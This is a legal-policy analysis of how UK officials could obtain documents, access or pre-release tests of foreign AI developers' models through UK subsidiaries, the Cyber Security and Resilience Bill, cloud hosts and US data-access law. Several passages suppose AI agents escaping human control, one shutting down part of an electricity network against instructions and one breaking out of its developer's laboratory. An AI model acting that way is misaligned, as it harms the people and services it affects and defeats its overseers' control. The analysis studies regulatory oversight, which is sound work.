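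Judges still want firm evidence of an arrangement. Jacobs adopted an earlier judge's statement that a close relationship, such as that of parent and subsidiary, is not generally enough without "more specific and compelling evidence". In his case, Kuwait's state pension institution was the claimant, and the defendants wanted documents held by other Kuwaiti bodies, including the public prosecutor. He refused to treat these bodies as one just because they belonged to the same state, and Mondaq's *High Court considers whether third party's documents are in party's practical control* reports that he found no practical control. But the test can be met. Dechert's *English High Court Rules That Party Has De Facto Control* (2025) describes a recent case in which claimants suing Associated Newspapers had to search documents held by third parties.

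For an AI developer, a shared drive that London staff could search freely would be good evidence of practical control, unless the parent had restricted what they could use it for. A settled practice of sending the subsidiary whatever it needed to answer UK regulators would also be good evidence. Sending documents on a few past occasions would not be enough because, according to Cooper, there must be a standing consent or a promise to meet future requests, although repeated behaviour can imply one.

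If a director of the UK subsidiary is also an executive of its parent, that probably wouldn't help officials much in obtaining the parent's documents. Jason Kwon, a senior executive of the American business, was a director of OpenAI UK until February 2024, according to Companies House. Someone in that position sees the parent's documents through their role at the parent, which doesn't give the subsidiary a right to them.

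If Delaware or California law governs the agreement between the two companies, an English court must use that law to decide what the subsidiary is entitled to see. A US ban on sharing documents about models would not automatically excuse the subsidiary from producing documents it controlled. In lawsuits, the company resisting disclosure must prove a real risk of punishment abroad, and the court weighs that risk against the importance of the documents. Cooper adds that English courts do not lightly order a company to break its own country's criminal law. This caution would help the London subsidiary less than its parent, because the subsidiary's own country is the UK.

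### Being able to use a model and being allowed to share it

These cases concern documents that already exist. A model's answer to a question nobody has asked yet is not a document, so a power to demand documents doesn't let officials test the model. To allow testing, the statute would have to require the subsidiary to run a test or to let AISI run one.

Suppose a researcher in London can log in to the example company's new model, which runs on machines in the United States. She could type in AISI's questions, and her version might lack the safety filters that customers get. But the parent gave her the login for her own research and can set conditions on its use. Neither she nor the subsidiary has authority to lend it to anyone else. If she let AISI use it without the parent's permission, she could lose her job, and the testers might be breaking the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which prohibits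 unauthorised access to computers.

Parliament could provide the missing authority by requiring a UK company to use whatever access its staff have, and by protecting the company and its staff from liability in the UK. Section 100 of the Online Safety Act may already come close to imposing such a duty, since Ofcom can send an information notice to anyone who appears able to generate the information. Lord Diplock's test in *Lonrho* depends on a legal right, but a company with a working login is arguably "able" to generate a model's answers even without the owner's permission. The subsidiary would reply that Parliament can't have meant to make it misuse someone else's computer. A court might well agree unless the statute made clear that the owner's consent was unnecessary.

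Even with clear wording, the parent could cancel the login within minutes of hearing about the notice. The subsidiary could then truthfully say it could no longer run the test. A statute could forbid UK companies to give up access after receiving a notice, but the parent would be cancelling the access, not the London subsidiary.

Officials could still find out what the researchers had already learned. In lawsuits, control includes documents that a party used to have, so a party that loses documents still has some duty to account for them. An access statute could similarly require the subsidiary to list the staff who had access when the notice arrived, explain what they had used the model for, and hand over the results it had saved.

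### Shared liability under Schedule 15

Officials could put more pressure on the parent if it were liable for the subsidiary's failures, or if the subsidiary's money were at risk when the parent refused. Schedule 15 to the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows both.

Ofcom begins enforcement with a provisional notice of contravention, which tells a company that Ofcom has grounds to think it has broken the Act. If the company provides a regulated service, Ofcom may give the notice jointly to it and its parent, its subsidiary or another company with the same parent. Ofcom may also give its final decision to the companies jointly. They are then "jointly and severally liable", so Ofcom can recover the whole fine from any one of them. If the decision orders the provider to take steps, every company that received it is responsible for complying.

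The parent can be liable for the provider's failure without having contributed to it. It can avoid liability only if it controls the provider through a majority of the votes and satisfies Ofcom that it has no other kind of control, such as a right to appoint most of the directors. Few parents of wholly owned subsidiaries could show this. A subsidiary or fellow subsidiary is liable only if its own acts or omissions contributed to the failure. Ofcom must give any of these companies a chance to respond before fining it. The Schedule provides for companies formed under foreign law, so Parliament evidently expected some of the liable companies to be foreign.

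The result depends on which company provides the service. If an American parent provides it, as the example company's parent does, Ofcom can act against the parent directly but can add the London subsidiary only if the subsidiary contributed to the breach. If an Irish company in an American group were the provider, Ofcom could hold the American parent jointly liable whether or not it contributed. A London company in the same group would be liable only if it had contributed.

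Schedule 15 sets out who is liable for a failure, not who can receive an information notice, so Ofcom must rely on section 100 to demand documents from a parent. FSMA's rules on connected persons, by contrast, let regulators send a demand to the parent but don't make it liable for the firm's own failures. An AI statute would need both kinds of rule to let officials question the whole group and also fine it.

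The Schedule could still matter after a provider ignored an information notice. Suppose an AI statute copied these rules and the Delaware parent refused to let AISI test the new model. The regulator could fine the parent and the London subsidiary jointly, and collect the money from the subsidiary's British bank account, but only if the subsidiary had contributed to the refusal. A subsidiary that only forwarded the notice to Delaware probably wouldn't have contributed. If its lawyers had helped plan the refusal, or its staff had deleted test results, it probably would have. The hardest case would be a subsidiary whose researchers could have run the test but did nothing. It would be unfair to punish the subsidiary for that omission unless it had a duty to run the test, or at least permission.

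### Two versions of the London subsidiary

Some developers' London subsidiaries may only do sales, unlike the example company's. The table compares what officials could obtain from a sales office and from a subsidiary whose researchers use the new model, if a statute let officials demand documents and require tests.

| What officials want | Sales staff only | Researchers use the new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
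| British sales figures and customer contracts | If held in London | If held in London |
| Plans for a British launch | If the parent has shared them | If the parent has shared them |
| Existing test results for the new model | Only if the parent has sent them | Yes, if held in London or within the subsidiary's control |
| New tests of the new model | No | Only while the parent leaves the logins on, and if the statute overrides its restrictions |
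| Copy of the weights | No | Very unlikely |
| Information about the internal model | Very little | Yes, if London staff have used it |

Staff at the sales office may learn a model's launch date months in advance so that they can prepare customers, and an email about that date could prove that the parent intends to supply the model in the UK. But sales staff can normally demonstrate only models that are already on sale, which AISI could test by opening an ordinary account.

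The research subsidiary's most valuable material is probably its researchers' written records. AISI would learn more from a file showing that the model had helped a tester break into a bank's computers than from a few hours of supervised prompting. The researchers may also know about failed experiments that nobody recorded, so officials would want a wider interview power than the Online Safety Act's, which would not cover the subsidiary's staff.

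The subsidiary's files are no substitute for testing by AISI. The parent chose which experiments to run and which results to share with the subsidiary, so the files could be misleading about the model even if nobody lied.

### Whether developers would move access or staff abroad

One objection is that developers would keep unreleased models away from London. If a login there exposed a model to a government test, a cautious parent company might restrict new models to staff in California. Britain could then lose both the information and the research jobs.

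Moving the researchers would be expensive. OpenAI's planned office at King's Cross has room for 544 people and should open in 2027, according to Greenberg in *OpenAI Announces Permanent Office in London*. City AM calculates that Anthropic's UK staff cost an average of almost £560,000 each a year. It would make little sense to pay people that much and then stop them from using the newest models. But a developer could base its next researchers elsewhere without moving anyone, and its British plans can change quickly. Greenberg notes that OpenAI announced the office shortly after withdrawing from planned UK data centres.

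Developers also have less disruptive options. The parent could let London researchers use a model remotely but stop them from saving anything on machines in the UK. It could limit their access to named projects, following *Unilever v Gillette*, and state in the agreement that the subsidiary has no right to any other documents. These steps would slow the research only slightly, and many developers may already take some of them to protect their secrets.

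A parent could also employ the London researchers itself, so that the subsidiary had no access. This would probably backfire, because the parent would then have its own staff and place of business in the UK, making it much harder to deny that it carried on business there. Officials could more easily show that the parent met a UK-link test and deliver a notice to it.

How far developers would go to avoid notices to their UK subsidiaries would depend on what else the statute covered. If officials could demand access only through a UK subsidiary, a developer could put its model beyond their reach by closing its London laboratory, and developers without a laboratory in Britain would have an advantage over those with one. If the main duty fell on any developer that supplied AI models to people in the UK, a developer could not avoid it by moving its researchers abroad. Parliament could then design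 notices to subsidiaries mainly for obtaining documents and checking the parent's answers, which would give developers much less reason to leave.

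## The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and overseas AI suppliers

Officials could also approach a foreign developer through the British businesses that use its models. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a regulator impose duties on a company abroad because a British electricity network or hospital depends on it, even if the company has no UK subsidiary. Critics argue that a clause the government added in October 2026 would go further by letting officials inspect and test foreign AI models.

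### Whom the rules cover

The Bill mainly amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations), which Britain made to implement an EU directive. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025), the regulations apply to operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. These organisations must take proportionate steps to secure their computer systems, and must report incidents that significantly disrupt their services. Twelve regulators enforce the rules, each in its own sector.

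The Regulations protect services from failures in the systems they rely on. They do not limit how capable or dangerous a product may be, so a developer does not break them if a criminal uses its model to plan an attack on a hospital. A regulator would take an interest in the model only if its failure, or an attack on the computers running it, could interrupt a protected service.

The Bill would extend the Regulations to several kinds of supplier, because an attacker can often reach an important organisation through a company that works for it. In 2024 attackers broke into a payroll provider for the Ministry of Defence and exposed the records of more than 270,000 military personnel, reservists and veterans. The table lists the main classes of company that the amended Regulations would cover, and whether the example company's Delaware parent might belong to each.

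| Class | Main test | Delaware parent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator of an essential service | Runs a large enough service in one of the listed sectors | No |
| Data centre operator | UK data centre of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if it serves only the operator's own business | No, its models run in the US |
| Digital service provider | Online marketplace, search engine or cloud service, unless the provider is a small business | Arguable |
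| Managed service provider | Manages customers' IT and has access to their systems, unless it is a small business | Only if it runs a customer's IT |
| Critical supplier | A regulator has designated it | Possible |

The data centre thresholds are based on rated IT load, which is roughly the electrical power available to the computers inside. Baroness Kidron wanted to let Ofcom include a smaller data centre if an incident there would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Neither the thresholds nor her amendment would help AISI with the new model, because it is stored in the United States.

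The "arguable" entry depends on how the Regulations define cloud computing. A business that pays to use the Delaware parent's models over the internet is buying a share of a large pool of computing power, which is close to that definition. If that is enough, the parent is already a digital service provider and no regulator needs to designate it. Kidron and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list of digital services to find out whether the government thought the definition included generative AI.

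A developer might also count as a managed service provider if its AI agent maintains a customer's computers. Clement-Jones proposed excluding companies that only license or support software, unless they have continuing administrative access to the customer's systems. A developer would probably have that access if it operated the agent for its customers, but probably not if it only sold them the agent to run themselves.

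### Foreign companies and penalties

Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the regime covers any company that provides relevant services in the UK, wherever it is established. A cloud company in Seattle with British customers would therefore have to comply and nominate a UK representative to deal with its regulator. Regulators could require information held overseas but carry out physical inspections only in the UK, much as Ofcom can under the Online Safety Act.

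Express rules like these would let the government avoid most of the argument it lost in *KBR*. A foreign cloud company could still dispute that it provided a service in the UK, but it could not plausibly argue that Parliament had not considered companies abroad.

As introduced in November 2025, the Bill set two main bands of civil penalty. The maximum was £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, for the more serious breaches, and £10 million or 2% for the rest. A company that disobeyed a national security direction, a separate kind of order from ministers, could face a civil fine of up to £17 million or 10% of turnover. For a large AI developer, the percentages matter far more than the fixed sums.

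### Designating a critical supplier

A regulator could designate a company as a critical supplier if four conditions were met:

1. The company supplies goods or services directly to an operator that the regulator oversees.
2. It relies on network and information systems to do so.
3. An incident affecting those systems could disrupt an essential service or another service that the Regulations cover.
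4. The disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or on daily life somewhere in the UK.

The regulator would have to give the company its reasons and a chance to object. The Information Commission, which oversees digital and managed service providers, could designate their suppliers in the same way.

These conditions do not mention AI, and they do not require the supplier to have an office or many customers in Britain. Lord Ravensdale proposed that no company should become a critical supplier solely because it served a single operator, and that regulators should first consider how many operators relied on it and how easily they could replace it. His amendment would have been needed only if the Bill allowed regulators to designate a supplier because of one important customer.

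### How AI came into the Bill

When the Lords first debated the Bill in July 2026, the government said that "the scope of the NIS regulations is precise", in a speech that Westminster Brief reproduces. It called the Regulations a targeted security measure and said the government regulated only where it had to.

Over the summer, peers tried to widen that scope. Besides the amendment about AI products, Kidron proposed letting AISI or the Information Commission bring a small digital provider into scope if it posed a disproportionate risk to public safety or national security. Lord Tarassenko wanted digital providers that relied on AI to follow guidance from AISI. Peers also called for emergency powers, including an "AI kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

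Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* that the government's own additions, proposed in August, included a possible ban on buying from risky vendors. The ban would bind the British customer, so it would not require any power over the foreign company. It would stop an energy firm from using a suspect model but would not give officials any information about the model.

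In September ministers rejected the amendments that would have included AI vendors, but within weeks they had partly changed their minds. In his October statement Narayan said the government was considering how the regime could protect against "loss of control risks", meaning the danger that an AI system acts outside its operators' control. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled a new clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The Lords agreed to the clause before the end of the month.

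The clause concerns incidents in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, may have escaped human oversight or control. The word "may" matters because investigators often can't tell at first whether an agent escaped control, followed a bad instruction or was hacked. Much of the detail would come later in regulations, after consultation with industry.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gave the most alarmed account. In Smith's view, the clause would let the government regulate "AI companies located anywhere in the world". The government would have broad discretion to inspect them, test their platforms and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. Smith also complained that the government had introduced the clause so late that peers and MPs would have only one real chance to examine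 it.

The government, by contrast, presents the clause as a narrow power to investigate incidents at the operators of important services.

Both accounts depend on the Bill's term "regulated person", which covers the classes in the table above, including critical suppliers once a regulator has designated them. Smith argues that if an energy company or data centre uses a foreign developer's AI model, the developer could be designated a critical supplier and so come within the new powers.

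### The example company as supplier to an energy firm

Suppose the Delaware parent supplies a model to a British firm that runs a regional electricity network. The firm is an operator of an essential service, so the energy regulator could consider designating its suppliers. Whether the parent meets the conditions for designation depends on how the firm gets and uses the model.

| Use of the model | Does the developer supply the firm directly? | Could an incident at the developer cut off electricity? | Could the regulator designate the developer? |
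| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers customers' questions about bills, through the parent's website | Yes | Very unlikely | Probably not |
| Helps to control the network, through the parent's website | Yes | Yes, if staff could not quickly take over | Yes |
| Helps to control the network, bought through a cloud marketplace | Doubtful | Yes, if the parent's systems still run the model | Doubtful |
| Helps to control the network, using weights that another developer published | Very doubtful | Unlikely | Probably not |

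The second row supports Smith. A developer in Delaware with no British staff could become a critical supplier through a single contract if a failure of its systems could black out a region. The four conditions do not limit designation to British companies or to traditional suppliers such as makers of network equipment. The government's description of the power as one over operators is therefore legally too narrow, even if no regulator ever designates an AI developer.

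The other rows count against Smith. Most businesses use AI for work such as drafting emails, and losing it for a day would only be a nuisance. Even if an energy firm used a model to control its network, its engineers might be able to manage without it, and then a failure at the developer would not meet the third condition.

Smith goes too far in suggesting that the developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download, could be covered in the same way. If the energy firm downloads the weights and runs the model on its own computers, it is hard to say that the developer supplies the firm directly. An incident affecting the developer's computers also would not stop the firm's copy from working. The regulator would do better to deal with the energy firm, or with whichever company installed and maintains the model for it.

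The marketplace case is less certain. If the energy firm's only contract is with the cloud company, the cloud company is the obvious direct supplier, and the parent might argue that it supplies the firm only indirectly. But the cloud company is also covered as a digital service provider, so the Information Commission could consider designating the parent as a supplier to the cloud company. That designation would require the parent to be important to the cloud service, and it might be only one of dozens of developers in the marketplace.

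On a fair reading, the Bill could reach a few foreign developers whose models had become part of essential services, but it would not give the government power over AI companies in general. However, Part 3 would let ministers widen the Bill's scope later by making regulations that bring in new sectors and set duties for the companies in them. If ministers concluded that frontier AI had become essential to the economy, they might try to include its developers directly, without showing that any one of them could cause a blackout.

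Smith also warns that regulation could leave Britain waiting for new models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The Bill was not yet law, so it can't have caused those delays, but they show that developers sometimes treat Britain as a separate market. Rather than delay a release, a developer worried about designation could more simply refuse to let electricity networks use its models for anything critical, and keep its other British customers.

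### What investigators could examine after an incident

Suppose the energy firm's AI agent shuts down part of the network against instructions, and investigators suspect that it escaped control. They could begin in Britain with the firm's records of what the agent did and what staff told it to do. The firm would also have an account on the parent's website. If investigators could require the firm to rerun the task under supervision, they could test a foreign model without sending a notice to Delaware.

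The parent could frustrate such a test by closing the account or changing the model, just as it could cancel a London researcher's login. It might also be the only company with records of the agent's reasoning or of similar failures elsewhere. A regulator that had already designated the parent could require those records even if they were in the United States. If it had not, the regime would not cover the parent when its help was most useful, and designation would take time.

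Even then, officials could not inspect the parent's American data centre. They could ask it to run tests and send the results, similar to what Ofcom can require under the Online Safety Act. The regulations would determine how much further they could go, for instance whether they could demand the version of the model without its safety filters.

All this depends on somebody reporting the incident. Reporting under the NIS Regulations has been poor, with companies reporting only 13 incidents in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Under the Bill, a company would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that the duty would include some significant incidents that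 had not disrupted a service. This should produce more reports, but they will still not include an agent that escapes control unnoticed.

### Why this is not pre-release access

Unlike AISI's pre-release tests, an investigation under the October clause could begin only after something had gone wrong or might have gone wrong, and it would have to involve a regulated company. The example company's new model has no British customers and runs no part of an essential service, so there would normally be no incident to investigate.

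Designating the Delaware parent would not change this much. It would be a critical supplier because of the model it supplied to the energy firm and the systems behind that model. A regulator could ask about those systems, but the parent could reply that a different model, still in the laboratory, had no bearing on the electricity supply.

The clause might come closer to an access notice in two situations. The first is after an incident, when the parent might offer the energy firm a new model as the remedy. A regulator investigating the failure could reasonably want to know whether the new model had the same fault, and might ask to see it tested before the firm installed it. That would be a kind of pre-release test, but limited to one fault and one customer.

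In the other situation, the internal model escapes from the parent's laboratory and breaks into the energy firm's network, which a pre-release test should have prevented. The firm would have to report the attack, and investigators would have good reason to examine the model. But they would have no power over the parent unless it was already a regulated person, and the attack alone would not make it one.

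Part 4 of the Bill might offer ministers more, because it would let them give a regulated person directions that were necessary and proportionate for national security. If the Delaware parent were a critical supplier and its next model was due to replace the one controlling the electricity network, ministers might direct it to have the new model tested first. They would need a national security reason that concerned the network, and a general wish to learn what frontier models can do would not be enough. Most developers would not be regulated persons, so ministers could not give them these directions.

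Lord Clement-Jones proposed something much closer to an access power. One of his amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to Be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) refers to a new clause giving AISI powers to set standards, inspect and enforce. A regulator with these powers would not have to wait for an incident at an energy firm. The clause would still have needed a UK-link test for deciding which foreign developers AISI could inspect, and a duty on developers to let AISI use models not yet on sale.

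Pressure to extend the Bill continued into November, when the Lords National Resilience Committee urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber security regulation and concluded that the Bill fell short of the standards the country needed (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' amendments on 7 December, Business Quarter reports. At this stage the two Houses can normally consider only the points on which they still disagree, so a general power of access to frontier models would almost certainly need another bill.

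## Notices to cloud hosts, model marketplaces and other distributors

Officials might not need to approach the developer's group, because developers rent many of the computers that store and run their models, and they sell through other companies. Some of these hosts and distributors have staff and data centres in Britain. Ofcom can already seek information from some businesses that support a regulated service, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make cloud and data centre companies protect their own systems. Neither regime lets officials test a customer's model. An AI statute could give them that power, but it would be of little use unless the hosts and distributors had a model that officials could test.

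### What each company holds

A cloud company may rent computers to a developer, which installs its own software and trains or runs its models on them. It may also operate a marketplace, where it runs a developer's finished model itself and charges customers for using it. A reseller buys access from the developer or a marketplace and passes its customers' questions along. An app company builds a product, such as a legal research tool, on a model it reaches over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each do several of these jobs, so a notice to one of them would have to specify which part of the business it concerned.

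| Job | What the company normally holds | What it could give officials without the developer's help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting computers to the developer | The developer's encrypted files, billing and usage records, sometimes the encryption keys | Usage records, and the files if it can decrypt them |
| Running the model in a marketplace | A working copy of the weights, an interface, some customers' prompts and the answers | An account on the model, and possibly a look inside it |
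| Reselling access | An account with its supplier, customer contracts, perhaps logs | Use of its account until the supplier closes it |
| Offering an app | The app's code and its users' conversations | Use of the app |

An app is a poor way to test a model because its maker usually adds hidden instructions and filters. If a legal research tool refuses to explain how to make a bomb, AISI learns little about the underlying model. An app store can offer even less, because it normally has only the software that a phone needs to contact the model.

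### Amazon's marketplace

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs a model marketplace called Bedrock. Developers upload their models to an escrow account, and Bedrock has permission to run them for customers, according to AWS documentation quoted in a 2024 forum answer, *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*. AWS says in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that developers can't enter the accounts from which it runs their models. AWS therefore controls a working copy of each model it sells this way, and could open an account for AISI without asking the developer.

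An AWS engineer may not be able to read a stored file of model weights. Poolside, a developer whose models run on Amazon Bedrock, says the stored copies are encrypted.

AWS also limits what its own staff can see of customers' prompts, under a policy it calls "zero operator access", but there are exceptions. According to a November 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company normally keeps all prompts and answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review any that its software flags. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only flagged prompts and answers. It does not share what it keeps with the developers. In June, however, AWS's *Data retention* said customers could use Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only if they let AWS share their prompts with Anthropic. AWS may have changed its policy, or the two pages may describe different regions,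 since the November text comes from the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud. Officials who wanted these logs might therefore have to ask both AWS and Anthropic.

Microsoft had a similar arrangement for OpenAI's models in 2025. It ran them in its own data centres and did not pass customers' prompts to OpenAI. Google sells its Gemini models through its own cloud business, so the distributor and the developer belong to the same group.

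Logs would help AISI see how people misuse a released model, but they wouldn't show what a skilled tester could get it to do. They would also expose the confidential work of thousands of businesses unconnected to the test.

A marketplace normally has only released models, because developers upload models to sell them and each extra copy increases the risk of theft. A marketplace may receive a new model a few days or weeks before its public launch, and a notice could in principle reach the model then. But the developer controls the length of that period, and could avoid it by launching on its own website first and uploading the model to the marketplace later the same day.

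### Encryption keys and confidential computing

The cloud host may have the new model months earlier, but perhaps only as an encrypted file, which nobody can read without a digital key. If the host manages the key, it can decrypt the developer's weights when the law requires it to, but it can't if only the developer has the key.

Many arrangements fall between these two. According to AWS, a Bedrock customer can adapt an existing model and encrypt the result with a key that the customer controls, while allowing Bedrock to use the key. Yet AWS's *Encryption of custom models* describes these models as "managed and stored by AWS". AWS can run the model while that permission lasts, but once the customer withdraws it, neither AWS nor an official with a notice can use the stored copy.

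Encryption protects the weights in storage, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone with full control of the machine could then copy them from its memory. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this. The processor keeps its memory encrypted and produces a signed record of the software it is running. The developer's system sends the decryption key only if that record matches the software it expects, so a host that altered the software to extract the weights would not receive it. In 2025 Google and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a service that uses this approach to let customers run Gemini models in their own buildings. If hosts began to receive access notices, developers that did not already use confidential computing would have a good reason to start.

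Parliament could respond by requiring hosts to keep a spare key, but the government has already had a similar dispute with Apple. Apple offered a type of cloud storage to which only the user had the key, and the government ordered it to provide a way in. According to Lawfare, Apple withdrew the feature from British users and challenged the order in a closed proceeding. Bloomberg Law's *UK Drops Demand for Apple Encryption ‘Backdoor’ on Americans* (2025) reports that the government gave up its demand for a way into American users' data in August 2025, after protests from senior American officials. Requiring spare keys to the weights of America's best models would probably provoke at least as much opposition, and the keys would be a valuable target for thieves.

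### Orders for papers in New York

Even if the host has the key, the notice must still make it produce something from the United States, and English judges were wary of such demands long before cloud computing. In *MacKinnon v Donaldson, Lufkin and Jenrette Securities Corporation* (1986), a claimant alleging fraud had obtained an order requiring an American bank, which was not a party to the case, to produce papers from its head office in New York. The claimant had served the order on the bank's London office. Mr Justice Hoffmann set it aside.

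Hoffmann separated two kinds of jurisdiction. Personal jurisdiction concerns whom a court can bring before it. The bank could hardly dispute that the court had this, since a branch, unlike a subsidiary, is part of the same legal person as its head office. Subject-matter jurisdiction concerns how far the court may regulate that person's conduct, and the claimant lost on this point. Hoffmann held that a court should not make a foreigner who is not a party to a case produce documents it holds abroad, unless the circumstances are exceptional. He was especially cautious about banks, because their documents concern their customers' affairs. If every country with a branch of the bank could demand documents from all the other branches, the bank would end up obeying whichever government could put the most pressure on it. A cloud company with offices in dozens of countries and thousands of customers'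 files has the same problem.

Judges have since allowed some orders against foreigners who were not parties to the case. In *Gorbachev v Guriev* (2022), the Court of Appeal upheld permission to seek documents from trustees in Cyprus, whose solicitors held the documents in England. In *LMN v Bitflyer* (2022), the High Court ordered foreign cryptocurrency exchanges to provide information that might help a victim trace stolen assets, and accepted that the case was exceptional enough to satisfy Hoffmann's rule. AISI could not easily use either case to reach the new model, because the weights are in the United States and nobody has stolen anything. Officials might argue, though, that the imminent release of a dangerous model was as urgent as a theft.

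Hoffmann's rule limited how the court used its general powers over evidence, so Parliament could override it with clear words. If an AI statute let officials send notices to "any person" who stored a model, without specifying location, an American host would cite both this case and *KBR* and probably win. The rule would help a host much less if its copy of the weights were in a data centre near London.

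### American law on customers' files

Even if UK law clearly required an American host to hand over the weights, American law might forbid it. The federal Stored Communications Act covers companies that offer storage or computer processing to the public. Section 2702, which FindLaw reproduces, bars them from knowingly disclosing the contents of communications they hold for a customer solely to store or process them. The ban also covers material a computer created by processing what the customer sent.

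Model weights fit that description fairly well, because training creates them by processing data the developer has uploaded. A court might doubt that a file of numbers is a communication at all, but a host is unlikely to give its customer's most valuable file to a foreign government while that question is open.

The Act's exceptions do not help AISI much. A host may disclose contents with the customer's consent, but a developer willing to consent could give AISI access itself. In an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, a host may disclose contents to a "governmental entity", but the Act uses that term only for American authorities. A host may also disclose contents in response to an order from a foreign government that has a suitable agreement with the United States.

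Britain has such an agreement. The UK-US Data Access Agreement, in force since October 2022, lets service providers in one country answer qualifying orders from the other without breaching restrictions on disclosure abroad, according to the US Department of Justice's *Landmark US-UK data access agreement enters force*. But as Daskal (2026), in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*, explains, the American law behind it was meant to give foreign governments direct access to non-Americans' data. An order for the Delaware parent's new model would fail on several grounds, which appear in the text of the US Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom*:

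- The order must seek information about a serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least three years. AISI's tests are not criminal investigations.
- A UK order may not intentionally target a company incorporated in the United States, such as the Delaware parent.
- Officials may not target someone else to get information about such a company, so they could not use the London subsidiary's cloud account as a way round.
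- The order must identify a specific account, person, device or similar target, and can demand only data. It could not make a host run a new test.

Parliament could not solve this by making refusal of an access notice a crime with a three-year sentence. Officials would then have a serious crime to investigate, but the suspect would still be an American company. Baker Botts' *Bilateral Data Sharing Agreement Between US and UK Enters into Force* says the agreement does not apply to strictly civil matters, so a notice with only a civil penalty would be further outside it.

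Under the American law, these agreements also "shall not create any obligation that providers be capable of decrypting data", as another article in Lawfare notes. A host without the key would therefore have a second ground for objecting to a notice.

Nothing in the agreement stops Britain from using other powers. It just wouldn't protect a host that broke American law by obeying them.

The Stored Communications Act places fewer limits on disclosing records that do not reveal contents. A host may give these records to anyone except an American governmental entity, so the Act would not stop it from telling British officials how many chips a developer had rented and for how long.

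### Confidentiality under the cloud contract

The contract might still forbid disclosure. Cloud contracts normally oblige the host to keep a customer's information confidential, except when the law requires disclosure. Whether that exception covers UK law depends on its wording and on which country's law governs the contract. A contract between two American companies will usually fall under the law of an American state. Parliament could protect the host from liability for damages in British courts, but the customer could still sue in a state such as California.

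A developer could also ask an American court to block the disclosure in advance, as companies once asked an English court to do against American subpoenas. Quimbee's *X AG v. A Bank* describes how New York subpoenas demanded documents about three companies' accounts at the London branch of an American bank, and the companies asked an English court to forbid the branch to comply. Mr Justice Leggatt kept injunctions in place against the bank in 1983. British officials would find it hard to call a similar request against a British access notice outrageous, since an English court has given this protection itself.

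### The example company's US host

Suppose an AI statute expressly covered foreign cloud hosts, and officials sent a notice about the new model to the example company's US host. The host rents computers to the Delaware parent but does not run the model.

| What officials ask for | Could the host provide it alone? | Main legal obstacle | Value to AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of the weights | Only if it can decrypt them | Stored Communications Act and contract | High, if AISI can also get the software to run them |
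| An account on the new model | Probably not, because the parent controls the logins | No authority to enter the parent's system | High |
| Records of the chips rented and the dates | Yes | Contract | Would suggest that a large new model exists |

The host can object that it has done nothing wrong and that the notice forces it to break either British or American law. For the weights, the parent is the obvious company to ask, because it could comply without breaking the Stored Communications Act. Officials might answer that a company which earns billions of pounds in Britain can be expected to obey British law, and that banks have long operated under conflicting demands. That answer is unconvincing for the weights, because the host's British revenue is unrelated to the new model.

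Notices are easier to justify for usage records, because these reveal no trade secrets about how the model works and the United States has considered a similar requirement. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies should report when foreign customers used their computers to train large AI models. A British rule would require the same kind of information about American customers. The records would also give officials grounds to send the parent company a notice, if the statute let them act on reasonable suspicion based on computing power.

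A developer could avoid the rule by building its own data centres or renting from a company with no business in Britain. Building takes years, and renting is a limited option because few cloud companies can supply enough chips to train a frontier model. But the largest developers already run some of their own data centres, and those would have no outside host to receive a notice.

### Cloud companies as critical third parties

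British regulators have had direct powers over some cloud companies since July 2026. Under a 2023 amendment to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the Treasury can designate a company that serves financial firms as a "critical third party". It may do so if it thinks a failure or disruption of the company's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must first consult the regulators and let the company object.

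The first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July and covered one European company each from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the nine, although the Commons Treasury Committee had said in January that the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*).

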